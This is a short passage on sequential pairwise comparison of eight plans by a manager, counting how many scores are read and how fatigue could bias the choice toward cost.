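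The manager could also add plans in stages, comparing two at a time, keeping the winner and bringing in the next plan. Each comparison is then small enough for trade-offs, and a manager who weighs all four dimensions will end up with A whatever the order. Eight plans take seven comparisons, which means reading 56 scores if the manager rereads the current winner each time, compared with 32 for reading every score once. A tired manager might start rejecting each new plan on cost, and A would then be safe only if its price had already been removed or the manager had decided to check risk first.
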